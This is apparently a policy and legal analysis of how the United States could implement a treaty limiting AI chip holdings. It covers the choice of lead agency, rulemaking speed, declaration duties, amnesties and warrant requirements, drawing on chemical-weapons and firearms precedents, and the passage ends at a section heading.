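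The chemical schedules changed more slowly. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the Convention's members agreed on 27 November 2019 to add Novichoks and some other agents to the strictest schedule. The additions took effect 193 days later, on 7 June 2020. The criminal ban in the 1998 Act needed no update, because it covers any toxic chemical held for a harmful purpose. But the Commerce Department's reporting regulations contain their own copy of the schedules, so the department had to amend that copy before the additions could change what companies declared.

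Chip owners would also need some time to adjust, because a lower limit could turn lawful possession into a crime, and criminal law requires fair notice of what is forbidden. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to ban new drugs temporarily, under a statute that required 30 days' notice and a finding of imminent hazard to public safety. If an emergency chip limit required the same notice, it would expire just as the penalties began. The agency could instead send binding civil orders to individual owners at once and reserve prosecution for limits that the Executive Council had confirmed. It would need to know who those owners were, which is a reason to require reports from people whose holdings are well below the limit.

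Congress could also set a floor, perhaps 8 H100-equivalents, that the agency could not go below without new legislation. At sixfold progress a year, the agency would reach that floor in under five months.

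## The lead agency and its rulemaking procedure

Some agency would have to set the chip limit, design the reporting forms, hire inspectors and send owners their orders. Congress has to choose that agency and decide how quickly it may write its rules.

### How the 1998 Act divided the work

As National Authority under the 1998 Act, the State Department coordinates a group that includes the secretaries of commerce, defense and energy and the attorney general. Executive Order 13128 of June 1999 gave most of the work of running the reporting system to the Commerce Department. Chemical companies send their declarations to Commerce, which checks and combines them, and State passes the results to the OPCW. The order also lets Commerce obtain and execute inspection warrants, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. When foreign inspectors visit a plant, Commerce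 leads the American team that escorts them.

The same division would suit chips fairly well, since diplomats rarely know how to regulate a data centre, but it did not separate responsibilities cleanly for chemicals. State wrote separate rules on chemical samples and on enforcement, so companies had to follow rules from two departments. The rules that the Bureau of Export Administration proposed also excluded Defense and Energy sites, along with those of any other agency that asked. Government sites would be harder to separate out for chips, because cloud companies often keep government and private work in the same building. A chip statute should therefore give each building a single regulator.

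Congress also controlled who could join an inspection. An FBI agent must accompany every visit by the international team, and employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not attend. The Act does not explain these rules, but Congress probably required the agent because foreign inspectors might be spies, and excluded the two agencies because companies feared that a treaty visit would lead to fines for environmental or safety violations.

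A data-centre owner whose gas turbines lacked the right air permit would have the same fear. Excluding environmental staff would not weaken the treaty and might persuade more owners to admit inspectors without a warrant. Copying the FBI clause would be expensive, because chip inspectors might visit hundreds of clusters in the first four months. Congress could instead require an agent only at sites that do classified or other sensitive work.

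### Choosing an agency for chips

| Candidate | Expertise | Staff | Secrecy | Conflict of mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Writes the export rules for AI chips | Fewer than 600 in 2024 | Already handles confidential licence data | Belongs to a department that promotes American business |
| Energy Department | Runs supercomputers and nuclear security programmes | Large, with many contractors | Strongest, with its own clearance system | Owns covered clusters and wants more |
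| Commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Would have to hire chip specialists | None at first | Would have to build secure systems | Smallest, if regulation is its only job |
| New department | Depends on which offices it absorbs | None at first | Would have to build secure systems | Depends on its mandate |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under its former name, the Bureau of Export Administration, put one arms control treaty into effect for private industry. It also devised the performance measure that the draft agreement uses to count chips. Apart from its size, its main weakness is that its parent department, Commerce, has a financial interest in the industry it would be restraining, having taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. BIS also investigates chip smuggling, so an owner with hardware of doubtful origin would be reluctant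 to send it serial numbers.

The Energy Department would be regulating itself. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split up the commission in 1974, after critics had complained for years that it put promotion ahead of regulation.

A new body could avoid these conflicts but would probably start too late. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over its main powers a year after Congress created it in July 2010, even though it inherited staff from other agencies. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill would have the same problem if it had to meet a 120-day limit.

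Until recently, the best argument for a commission was its independence from the president. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to bar the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission except for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

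The ruling formally covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but its reasoning would also apply to a chip commission. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, which a chip commission would do routinely. On the same day, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new chip regulator would lack.

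Congress could still restrain the president indirectly. It could require a commission to have a quorum, which would let the Senate stop it from acting by refusing to confirm members. It could also require a supermajority vote that included members of the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might prevent an agency from acting quickly or at all, which is a serious defect for a treaty with a 120-day limit. Protection from dismissal would also give every owner an extra constitutional argument against an order to move chips, and would probably fail anyway.

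Presidential control also poses a risk to the treaty, because a president who wanted to favour American AI companies could tell the agency to go slowly, and other treaty members would know this. Fixed statutory deadlines and regular reports to Congress would help, though neither could force a president determined to delay to act.

On balance, BIS seems the best lead agency for private owners, with State as the National Authority and specialists on loan from Energy. Congress should name BIS in the statute to avoid the delay that followed when it left the choice to the President in 1998.

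### Does a treaty rule count as foreign affairs?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires notice and comment for most binding rules. Section 553 exempts a rule "to the extent that" it involves a military or foreign affairs function. The exemption also removes the usual 30-day wait between publishing a rule and putting it into effect. An agency carrying out an arms control treaty would be tempted to rely on this exemption.

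The government's best precedent for issuing a rule without inviting comments is *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Peña*. In 1991 the United States and Mexico agreed to recognise each other's commercial driving licences. The Federal Highway Administration carried out the agreement by adding a sentence to a footnote in its regulations. It did not invite comments, and a truckers' union sued. Judge Stephen Williams (1994), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the rule because it only implemented the agreement, which the United States would have broken without it.

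The footnote mostly affected Mexican drivers, but the exemption can also cover rules for American businesses. Williams relied on *WBEN v. United States*, a 1968 decision about a broadcasting agreement with Canada. In that case, another appeals court applied the exemption to a rule limiting the power at which American radio stations could broadcast before sunrise. A chip agency could argue that a limit on servers is much like that rule and should also be exempt.

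The foreign affairs argument is strongest for terms that the agency copies from the treaty, such as the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. But the agency would also have to settle much that the treaty leaves open, including which company in a corporate group must report, how to treat gaming cards, and what an owner must do about a broken chip. Because the APA exempts a rule only "to the extent that" foreign affairs are involved, a court could uphold the threshold and strike down the rest.

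*Peña* has two other limits. Williams assumed that Mexico was meeting its obligations, which the union did not dispute. A chip owner might well dispute whether China was meeting its own, and the government might have to respond with intelligence it wanted to keep secret. The precedent also depends on an existing obligation. To meet the deadline, the agency would need to issue its rules before the treaty took effect, when it could not argue that delay would put the country in breach.

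Courts have disagreed about how to apply the exemption outside such cases. In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, asked whether public comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". The case concerned a programme, set up after the September 11 attacks, that required men from a list of mostly Muslim-majority countries to register with immigration officials. The Justice Department had taken comments on the general framework but not on the list. The court accepted this because public debate of the list could have exposed intelligence, offended other governments and slowed the response to a possible attack.

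A chip agency could likewise take comments on the general rules, then decide privately which sites to inspect first. *Rajah* gives less support for skipping comments on the rules, because a duty on every American owner of 24 H100s neither reveals intelligence nor offends a foreign government.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, used a similar test in *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* but demanded more evidence. In November 2018 the government denied asylum to people who crossed the Mexican border between official crossing points. It justified skipping public comment partly by citing negotiations with Mexico. The court rejected this in 2018 and again in 2020 because the government had not shown how a comment period would harm the talks. Many of the largest technology companies are based in the Ninth Circuit and could sue there unless Congress sent all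 challenges to another court.

A federal trial court in Washington has adopted a stricter test. In *E.B. v. Department of State*, the U.S. District Court (2022) considered a rule requiring people to have a passport before entering the annual US visa lottery. Judge Timothy Kelly held that the exemption applies only when a rule "clearly and directly" involves the kind of activity by which countries conduct their relations. He found that the passport rule did not qualify, although it concerned foreigners seeking visas.

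The State Department has tried to widen the exemption. In a notice published on 14 March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, predict that courts will reject this determination, partly because *Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Even if courts accepted it, it would not cover chips that stay within the country, including those that move between states.

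Later evidence supports the prediction. Donohue (2026) concludes in the Stanford Law Review that courts have narrowed the exemption. In March 2026 Judge Randolph Moss struck down much of a rule that cut the time for most appeals against deportation orders from 30 days to 10. The government had argued that faster deportations would build momentum with its international partners. Moss replied that this reasoning could let almost any immigration rule escape public comment. Ligon (2026), in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, listed the case as ongoing in April.

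Moss distinguished the deportation rule from rules that carry out obligations to another country, so his decision leaves *Peña* intact. A chip rule would fall somewhere between these two kinds of rule. An agency that relied on the exemption for its whole rulebook would take a large risk, because a court that finds a rule unlawful for lack of public comment usually cancels it. Owners would then have no duty to report until the agency had redone the rulemaking.

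### Good cause and the rush to beat a rule

Section 553 also lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The obvious argument for good cause in a chip rule is that an owner who reads the proposed rule in July can ship the servers abroad before it takes effect in December.

Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument but want evidence. In *Jorge Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025), the D.C. Circuit suspended a rule that barred many foreign drivers from getting commercial licences. The agency had issued the rule without notice because it expected a surge of applications. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, noting that after the agency announced new training requirements in 2021, the number of licences issued nearly doubled in the last month before the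 deadline.

The majority suspended the rule anyway, because the agency had not shown that a surge would endanger anyone. Drivers of the kind it wanted to exclude held about 5 percent of commercial licences but accounted for roughly 0.2 percent of fatal crashes. The agency had also ignored a statutory duty to consult the states, which it called impracticable, although the statute had no exception for impracticability. If Congress wants a chip agency to consult anyone before acting, it should add an emergency exception to that requirement.

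In the *East Bay* litigation, the Ninth Circuit was sceptical of the government's argument that advance notice would send more people to the border. It reasoned in 2020 that people can change their behaviour before any new rule takes effect, so accepting such arguments too readily would leave little of the comment requirement.

A chip agency would have a better case for good cause than either of these. A shipment abroad could put the hardware permanently out of reach, and the agency could point to past smuggling of export-controlled chips as evidence that some owners would try it. But owners would already have followed months of negotiations and a Senate debate, so a judge might question whether another 30 days of warning would make a difference. Good cause is therefore more convincing for a short standstill order than for the permanent rules. An agency could freeze the chips first and take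 comments on the permanent rules during the freeze.

### Writing the speed into the statute

Congress can spare the agency a dispute over these exemptions by passing a statute that overrides the APA's procedures. Under the APA, the override must be express.

The law could order the agency to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and lets the public comment afterwards. Whether this replaces ordinary notice and comment can depend on the law's wording. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration that it "shall" publish certain fees as an interim final rule and take comments later, and in *Asiana Airlines v. FAA* (1998) the D.C. Circuit held that this replaced the usual procedure. But in *California v. Azar* (2018) the Ninth Circuit considered health insurance laws under which departments "may" issue interim final rules, and held that ordinary notice and comment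 still applied.

The federal health department has worked this way on a timetable close to the draft agreement's. On 20 April 1983 Congress changed how Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals, and ordered interim rates by 1 September, 134 days later. The department met the deadline, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its procedure in 1994. But the department already had long experience with hospital payments, whereas a chip agency would be starting a new programme.

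A full exemption would be faster still. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from notice and comment and from ordinary judicial review under the APA. BIS used this exemption on 7 October 2022 to issue sweeping controls on chip exports to China, some of which took effect the same day. The exemption covers only functions under that Act, so rules on domestic chip ownership would need a separate one.

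The chemical weapons programme shows how much time such an exemption can save. The Bureau of Export Administration published an interim rule on chemical exports on 18 May 1999, before the President signed Executive Order 13128. Its rules for domestic factories went through notice and comment and took effect 226 days after the export rule was published.

But a domestic exemption would be harder to defend. American courts have long held that nobody has a right to trade with foreign countries, whereas the Constitution bars the government from taking a server from its owner without due process. Removing ordinary judicial review would also push owners towards constitutional claims, which take longer to resolve and do more damage to the statute if they succeed.

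Congress could also write the main rules into the statute, since the APA does not apply to Congress. Owners could then challenge the duty to report only on constitutional grounds, and the duty could begin on a fixed date even if the agency was late. But correcting a mistake would take another Act, so this method suits simple duties, such as reporting every chip and keeping it where it is, better than technical standards for seals and cameras.

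Whichever method Congress chooses, it should also address the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency that wants information from ten or more people must normally take comments on its form for 60 days and then send it to the White House budget office, which allows another 30 days for comments. This process can overlap with an ordinary rulemaking, so it often adds little delay. But if Congress waived notice and comment for the rule and left the form requirements in place, getting the form approved would become the longest step. The agency could seek emergency approval, but without valid approval it generally could not penalise an owner for failing to fill in the form.

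### The value of public comment

If the agency issues rules too quickly to take public comment, it may miss problems that chip owners know about and regulators do not. Mondaq's *Foreign Affairs Assertion May Impact Public Comment Timing for US Trade Rules* (2025) describes how public comments have often led agencies to correct errors and clarify ambiguities in proposed trade rules. Comments would also improve the draft agreement's definitions, since a university network engineer would quickly spot the problem with the bandwidth test.

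The export controls of October 2022 show the problem with repairing rules later. They restricted chips partly by the speed of their connections to other chips, and Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections. BIS replaced that test a year later and corrected the replacement in April 2024. Public comments might not have exposed the gap beforehand, since Nvidia had no reason to reveal it. Under a domestic rule, though, even an honest error could make a laboratory ship its servers away unnecessarily.

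Comments also help the agency in court. Judges ask whether an agency considered the important objections and had reasons for its answers. In the truck-driver case, the agency claimed that excluded drivers would easily find similar work, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had cited no support. A chip agency might similarly claim that owners lose little because they can still use their chips remotely. If hospitals and laboratories submitted comments with evidence about delays and confidential data, the agency could answer it or grant exceptions before anyone sued.

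Consulting only the affected companies is a possible compromise, especially where details are secret, but it is not necessarily quick. In 2020, the Transportation Security Administration proposed a rule on screening airport workers to airport operators alone and took nearly three years to finish it, according to a D.C. Circuit opinion (Srinivasan, 2025). Private consultation would also favour the largest chip owners, since smaller ones would be harder to find.

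An agency can keep some of these benefits by issuing an interim final rule and taking comments afterwards. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules on which agencies had taken comments only after issuing interim versions. But later comments would do little for the Boston biotechnology firm if its servers were already gone.

It would be better to take comments while diplomats are still negotiating. BIS could publish draft rules alongside the draft treaty and revise them before Congress votes. But the APA requires a formal proposal to cite the legal authority for the rule, and the chip statute would not yet exist. Congress could solve this by adding a sentence to the statute that accepts the earlier comments as sufficient and orders BIS to issue the rules within, say, 14 days of enactment. If negotiators changed the treaty at the last minute,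 BIS could issue the affected parts as interim rules and take comments on those alone.

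## Declaration duties, self-incrimination and amnesties

After BIS issues its rules, it has to find the chips, and it would depend heavily on owners to report small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. They would draw about 100 kilowatts, as millions of ordinary commercial customers do.

### Who reports, what and when

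Title IV of the 1998 U.S. Act requires reports from anyone who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a chemical covered by the Convention, or proposes to. Those verbs would not cover a company that keeps 24 unused H100s in crates. A chip statute should therefore require reports from anyone who owns, possesses or controls the chips.

Several parties could still be responsible for declaring each chip. Suppose ten companies each keep one server with eight H100 chips in a shared data centre. Under the draft agreement, the 80 chips are one covered cluster because they are in the same place, but each tenant has only eight and might not know what the others have. A leasing company might own some of the servers, and cloud customers might rent time on them.

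| Person | What they know | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the building | Which tenants are there | Collect each tenant's count and file the main report |
| Lessee or tenant running the servers | Chip types and network connections | Give these to the operator |
| Owner or leasing company | Serial numbers and where the servers went | File a separate list of serial numbers |
| Cloud customer | Only how much computing time it rents | None |

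BIS could compare the owner's list with the operator's and investigate any differences. The Boston biotechnology firm, as both owner and operator, would file once.

Title IV limits reports to the "minimum amount of information and data necessary" for the OPCW's work. For chips, the minimum is what governments need for their Article V registers. Requiring owners to also report how they used their chips would raise objections about trade secrets. Requiring them to report how they obtained the chips would be riskier, because some owners could not answer without admitting a crime.

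Owners would have to file well before the government's deadline of 120 days, perhaps by day 30. Scher and colleagues consider a staged alternative in which data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days to declare and consolidate their chips, and those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days. They warn that stages might give states more opportunities to hide chips. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring every owner to declare by the same date and staging only the transport of chips, since listing servers takes much less time than moving them.

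Title IV also exempts companies from reporting mixtures that contain less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical, or certain by-products that go straight into their waste. The exemption for unlinked gaming cards would serve the same purpose in a chip statute. BIS might also require a one-page notice from anyone with four or more H100-equivalents, to reach the owners whom a lower limit would newly cover.

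In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies training very large models or holding clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the draft agreement's limit, and BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report. The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. BIS had not yet issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. A new president would find it harder to cancel a reporting duty written into a statute.

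### Checking the answers and keeping them secret

Sales records would be the main check on what owners report. BIS could require chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors to list the serial number and buyer of each chip they had sold, then compare that list with the declarations. If nobody had declared a chip, BIS would ask the last known buyer to prove that it had resold, exported or scrapped the chip.

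Finding chips with faulty records would take a lot of work. If records were wrong for just 1 percent of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI has traced worldwide, governments would have to look for 157,000 chips. Second-hand sales would create more gaps in the records. The draft treaty asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, and Scher and colleagues decided against requiring formal registration of every sale above one H100-equivalent. They expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters. Congress could still require sellers to report used servers, since a private resale leaves no record of who has the server.

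Owners would also want to know who could read their declarations, since a list of every AI server in the country would be useful to thieves and competitors. Title IV exempts confidential business information from public records requests, and an official who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison. The government may publish such information in the national interest, but it must usually give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections. A chip statute could copy these protections, but it could not promise to keep the information within the United States, because the treaty would send the register to a Technical Body that China helps to oversee.

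### When a declaration amounts to a confession

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves. In the 1960s this protection made a federal gun registration law largely unenforceable, and a chip statute could have the same problem.

The U.S. National Firearms Act required people to register machine guns, short-barrelled shotguns and similar weapons if they had obtained them without following the Act's other rules. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered weapon. It reasoned that nearly everyone who had to register had already broken the law, and that registering would make prosecution more likely. The Court left the Act standing, but anyone who properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination had a complete defence to a charge of failing to register.

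The government had asked the Court to save the registration requirement by restricting how officials could use the information. The Court declined, and Congress added the restriction later that year. The amended Act gives registrants what lawyers call use immunity, meaning the government may not use a registration, directly or indirectly, as evidence against the registrant for a crime that occurred before or at the time of filing. Congress also moved the duty to register from the person who receives a weapon to the maker, importer or seller.

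In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amended National Firearms Act. The defendants argued that registration might incriminate them later, and the Court replied that the privilege against self-incrimination does not protect "a career of crime about to be launched".

The words "directly or indirectly" are essential. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a weaker immunity was inadequate for Communist Party members whom the government ordered to register, because investigators could still have used the forms as leads.

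A chip declaration would be less vulnerable to a self-incrimination challenge than the gun registry in *Haynes*, since most people filing one would have bought their chips lawfully. The Court distinguished rules aimed at people "inherently suspect of criminal activities" from regulations that apply to everyone, such as the duty to file a tax return. But an individual holding smuggled chips could argue that declaring their serial numbers would lead investigators to the crime. If a court agreed and the statute offered no immunity, the government could not punish that person for staying silent.

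Copying Title IV in full would make this worse, because it requires officials to share companies' reports with other federal agencies for the enforcement of "this Act or any other law". If a chip statute included that clause, BIS would have to pass declarations to smuggling investigators.

Most chip owners could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, because companies and universities do not have it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an officer must hand over company records even if they incriminate the officer personally, though prosecutors may not tell the jury who produced them. If a company must write a new declaration rather than hand over existing records, *United States v. Kordel* (1970) requires it to appoint someone who can answer for it without self-incrimination. That is easy for a university but may be impossible for a startup whose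 founder is its only employee, a situation that *Braswell* left unresolved.

Use immunity makes prosecution harder because prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from a source independent of the protected statement. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. To avoid such disputes, BIS should collect and date-stamp the sellers' records before the first declarations arrive, and keep the declarations away from its own smuggling investigators.

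Congress should be more cautious about relying on a second holding in *Freed*, which allowed convictions without proof that the defendants knew their grenades were unregistered. The Court reasoned that nobody would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades "is not an innocent act". Possessing a server is innocent, and a laboratory might easily not know that it had to report one. The 1998 Act is a better model for chips because it penalises only owners who "willfully" fail to report.

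### Amnesties, safe harbours and self-disclosure

Use immunity restricts the evidence prosecutors can use, but they can still bring charges. An amnesty forgives the crime itself, usually for people who comply by a set date. A safe harbour is a standing rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions, for example by correcting an honest mistake within 30 days. Voluntary self-disclosure means reporting one's own violation before the authorities discover it, in the hope of a lighter penalty. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already encourages this for export control violations, but it does not promise to drop the case. Someone with smuggled chips would probably want the certainty of an amnesty before coming forward.

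Earlier amnesties suggest the deadline matters a great deal. When Congress amended the National Firearms Act in 1968, it gave owners 30 days, until 1 December, to register their weapons without consequences. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, a weapon whose owner missed that date is contraband that can no longer be registered, and the owner must surrender or forfeit it. The law allows further amnesties of up to 90 days each, but the federal firearms bureau, ATF, has never declared one and has refused requests for one.

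By later estimates, owners registered roughly 60,000 weapons in those 30 days. Nobody knew how many existed, so the figure does not show whether the short deadline worked, but the deadline did remove any reason to wait for a better offer. Permanently closing a register of chips would be a mistake, because a treaty would still need to bring in any that turned up after the deadline.

New Zealand combined an amnesty with payment. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons and gave owners until 20 December to hand them in. The government paid up to 95 percent of a gun's base price. The auditor-general reported in 2020 that police had collected or modified about 61,000 newly banned guns. New Zealand had no register of most of these weapons, and estimates of the total ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so owners might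 have given up nearly all of the guns or only a quarter of them. Chip sales records would give BIS a better starting point.

From 2009, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) let people with secret foreign accounts avoid likely prosecution if they paid their back taxes and a penalty. Those who waited paid more, as the standard penalty rose from 20 percent of an account's highest balance in 2009 to 25 percent in 2011 and 27.5 percent in 2012. Waiting also became riskier because the Swiss bank UBS was giving the government its clients' names. By the time the IRS closed the main programme in 2018, it had collected $11.1 billion from 56,000 taxpayers. Participants also had to identify their banks and advisers, which helped the IRS find others. Annual disclosures fell from about 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017, though the IRS could not tell how much of the fall was because few secret accounts remained.

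### Canada's moving deadline

Canada's firearms amnesty was first set at two years but, after repeated extensions, will probably last more than seven. It began on 1 May 2020, when the government banned more than 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms and protected existing owners from prosecution. The government has since extended the amnesty four times. The Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Declaring an Amnesty Period* (2026), made in June, replaced the deadline of 30 October 2026 with one 90 days after the Supreme Court of Canada finishes with several challenges to the ban. According to the Government of Yukon's *Yukon Government reminds Yukoners federal firearms amnesty extends beyond October 30* (2026), a ruling is not expected before mid-2027.

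The deadline for compensation was much firmer. Individuals who wanted payment had to declare their guns between 19 January and 31 March 2026. Wilson put the number of declarations at 51,000 on 27 March in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (2026), a post for the gun owners' group Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights. The final count was over 68,000, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). So about a quarter of the declarations seem to have arrived in the last few days, which suggests that many owners took this deadline seriously.

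The government had expected to pay individuals for 136,000 guns, or up to 155,000 by other official figures that Wilson cites. Individuals declared between 44 and 50 percent of that number. PolySeSouvient, a Canadian gun-control group, notes in its *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) that about 8,600 of the declared guns are in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where provincial laws have kept the programme from operating. Collection ended in October, and by late November the government had not disclosed how many guns it had recovered.

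The extensions probably encouraged some owners to wait. In *REMINDER*, Wilson (2026) told members in October that they could let the old deadline pass "without worry". But the extensions cannot explain all of the shortfall. PolySeSouvient also blames misinformation and provincial resistance, and some owners may have expected the ban to fail in court.

The Canadian government argued that without the June extension, owners could have faced prison for keeping guns that the Supreme Court might later allow. In a June press release, PolySeSouvient (2026) objected that the minister had acted before anyone had asked for an injunction. Both points have some merit, and a chip agency would face the same choice as soon as an owner sued.

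Congress could make that choice easier by separating the duty to declare chips from the duty to surrender them. Canada's amnesty did not require owners of previously unrestricted rifles to report them, and the Canada Gazette acknowledges this will make compliance hard to measure. If American owners had to declare their chips by day 30 regardless of any litigation, the government could postpone surrender and still know where the chips were. A court could still suspend the duty to declare, as several did with company-ownership reports under the Corporate Transparency Act.

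Payment can also give owners a reason to wait. New South Wales, in Australia, opened a gun buyback on 2 November 2026 after the mass shooting at Bondi Beach the previous December. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946. The scheme pays up to A$1,000 per gun now but will pay up to A$10,000 for higher-value guns from early 2027, so owners of expensive guns have a reason to keep them until then. Chip owners would have more reason to delay, because their servers earn money in the meantime, so payments for prompt compliance should never increase with time.

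### A clause for smugglers and bad counters

A chip statute could combine these devices as follows:

- Owners who file a complete and truthful declaration by day 30 are safe from prosecution for having unlawfully bought or held the chips they list.
- The government may never use an individual's declaration, directly or indirectly, to prosecute that person for an earlier crime. It may still prosecute false statements.
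- Owners who correct an honest error within 30 days of discovering it pay no penalty, provided that BIS has not already found the error or announced an inspection.
- Only Congress may extend the deadline for declarations.

The second rule has to stay in force after the amnesty ends. A declaration filed after day 30 is an admission that the owner missed the deadline, so without immunity, a late owner could cite *Haynes* and refuse to file at all.

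Suppose a startup's founder used false paperwork to buy 124 H100s, smuggled 100 to China and still has 24 in a warehouse. If the company declares the 24 on time, the amnesty protects it and the founder from prosecution for buying and holding those chips. It does not cover the 100 that left the country. BIS could discover that those are missing by comparing the sale with the declaration, but then the founder would argue that the evidence came from the declaration, which is protected. Prosecutors could rebut that argument much more easily if BIS had already flagged the sale from the distributor's records. The company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so Congress could let prosecutors use the declaration against it.

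The founder might still hide all 124. Congress could reduce that temptation by forgiving the exports too, in return for the names of the buyers and shippers. This would help the government trace chips abroad, but it would let a serious smuggler escape punishment while competitors who obeyed export controls got nothing. A reduced sentence in exchange for full cooperation seems fairer, though fewer smugglers would accept it.

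In the second case, a university reports 14 H100s in its computing centre. Six months later, an auditor finds an eight-chip server that the physics department bought with a research grant and installed in the same building. The university has had an undeclared covered cluster of 22 H100s all along. It did not act wilfully, so it would owe no penalty under a standard like the 1998 Act's. If Congress chose stricter civil penalties, the third rule would protect the university as long as it reported the server within 30 days.

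BIS should make that protection depend on a proper initial count, in which staff check each room against purchasing records. Otherwise an owner could avoid looking for servers it would rather not declare. The exception for announced inspections is just as important, because without it an owner could run a hidden server until inspectors were on their way and then report it as an oversight.

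## Inspections and warrants

BIS would have to inspect sites to verify owners' declarations and look for undeclared chips. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes, so an owner who turns inspectors away can usually make the government get a warrant. An administrative warrant would be enough at most chip sites, and getting one need not take long. Inspections that another country demands because it suspects cheating are much harder to fit into American law.

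### When inspectors need a warrant

In 1963 a San Francisco tenant named Roland Camara refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that he was entitled to refuse, but it made such warrants easy to get. A judge could approve an inspection if the city had reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as their age or the time since the last visit, even if nobody suspected a violation in that home.

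*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied this approach to workplace safety. The owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho had refused to let an inspector look around. By five votes to three, the Court held that Congress could not authorise such inspections without a warrant. The government had argued that owners would use the delay to hide hazards. The Court replied that inspectors could get a warrant beforehand, without telling the owner, by showing that they had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

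Owners in a "closely regulated" industry have less protection. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, allows warrantless inspections of their businesses on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulatory scheme to work, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

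In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) kept this exception narrow. It voted 5–4 to strike down a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court had previously recognised only four closely regulated industries, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2015) lists as liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels because running one posed no comparable risk to the public, and because most of the rules hotels followed also applied to many other businesses.

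The Court also held that a business must have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little reads this as covering most government inspection programmes. A warrant satisfies the requirement because a judge has reviewed the inspection. For distributors' sales records, BIS could use a subpoena that the distributor may challenge in court before complying. The *Patel* majority added that an officer who feared tampering could guard the hotel register until the hearing. BIS could cite that passage if it posted someone at a loading dock while waiting for a judge to rule.

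Data centres would probably fail the *Patel* test today, because most of the rules they follow, such as building codes and air permits, apply to many businesses. A chip statute would regulate them specifically, and Congress could include findings about the danger of unmonitored AI training. Being new would not disqualify the industry. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court thought it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

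The argument is much weaker for small owners. The Boston biotechnology firm is not in the data-centre business, and a court would hesitate to put every hospital and university with three servers in the same category as a gun dealer. Yet the government would know least about small sites. The statute should therefore provide for warrants at every site and keep the exception as a fallback.

### From notice to warrant under the 1998 Act

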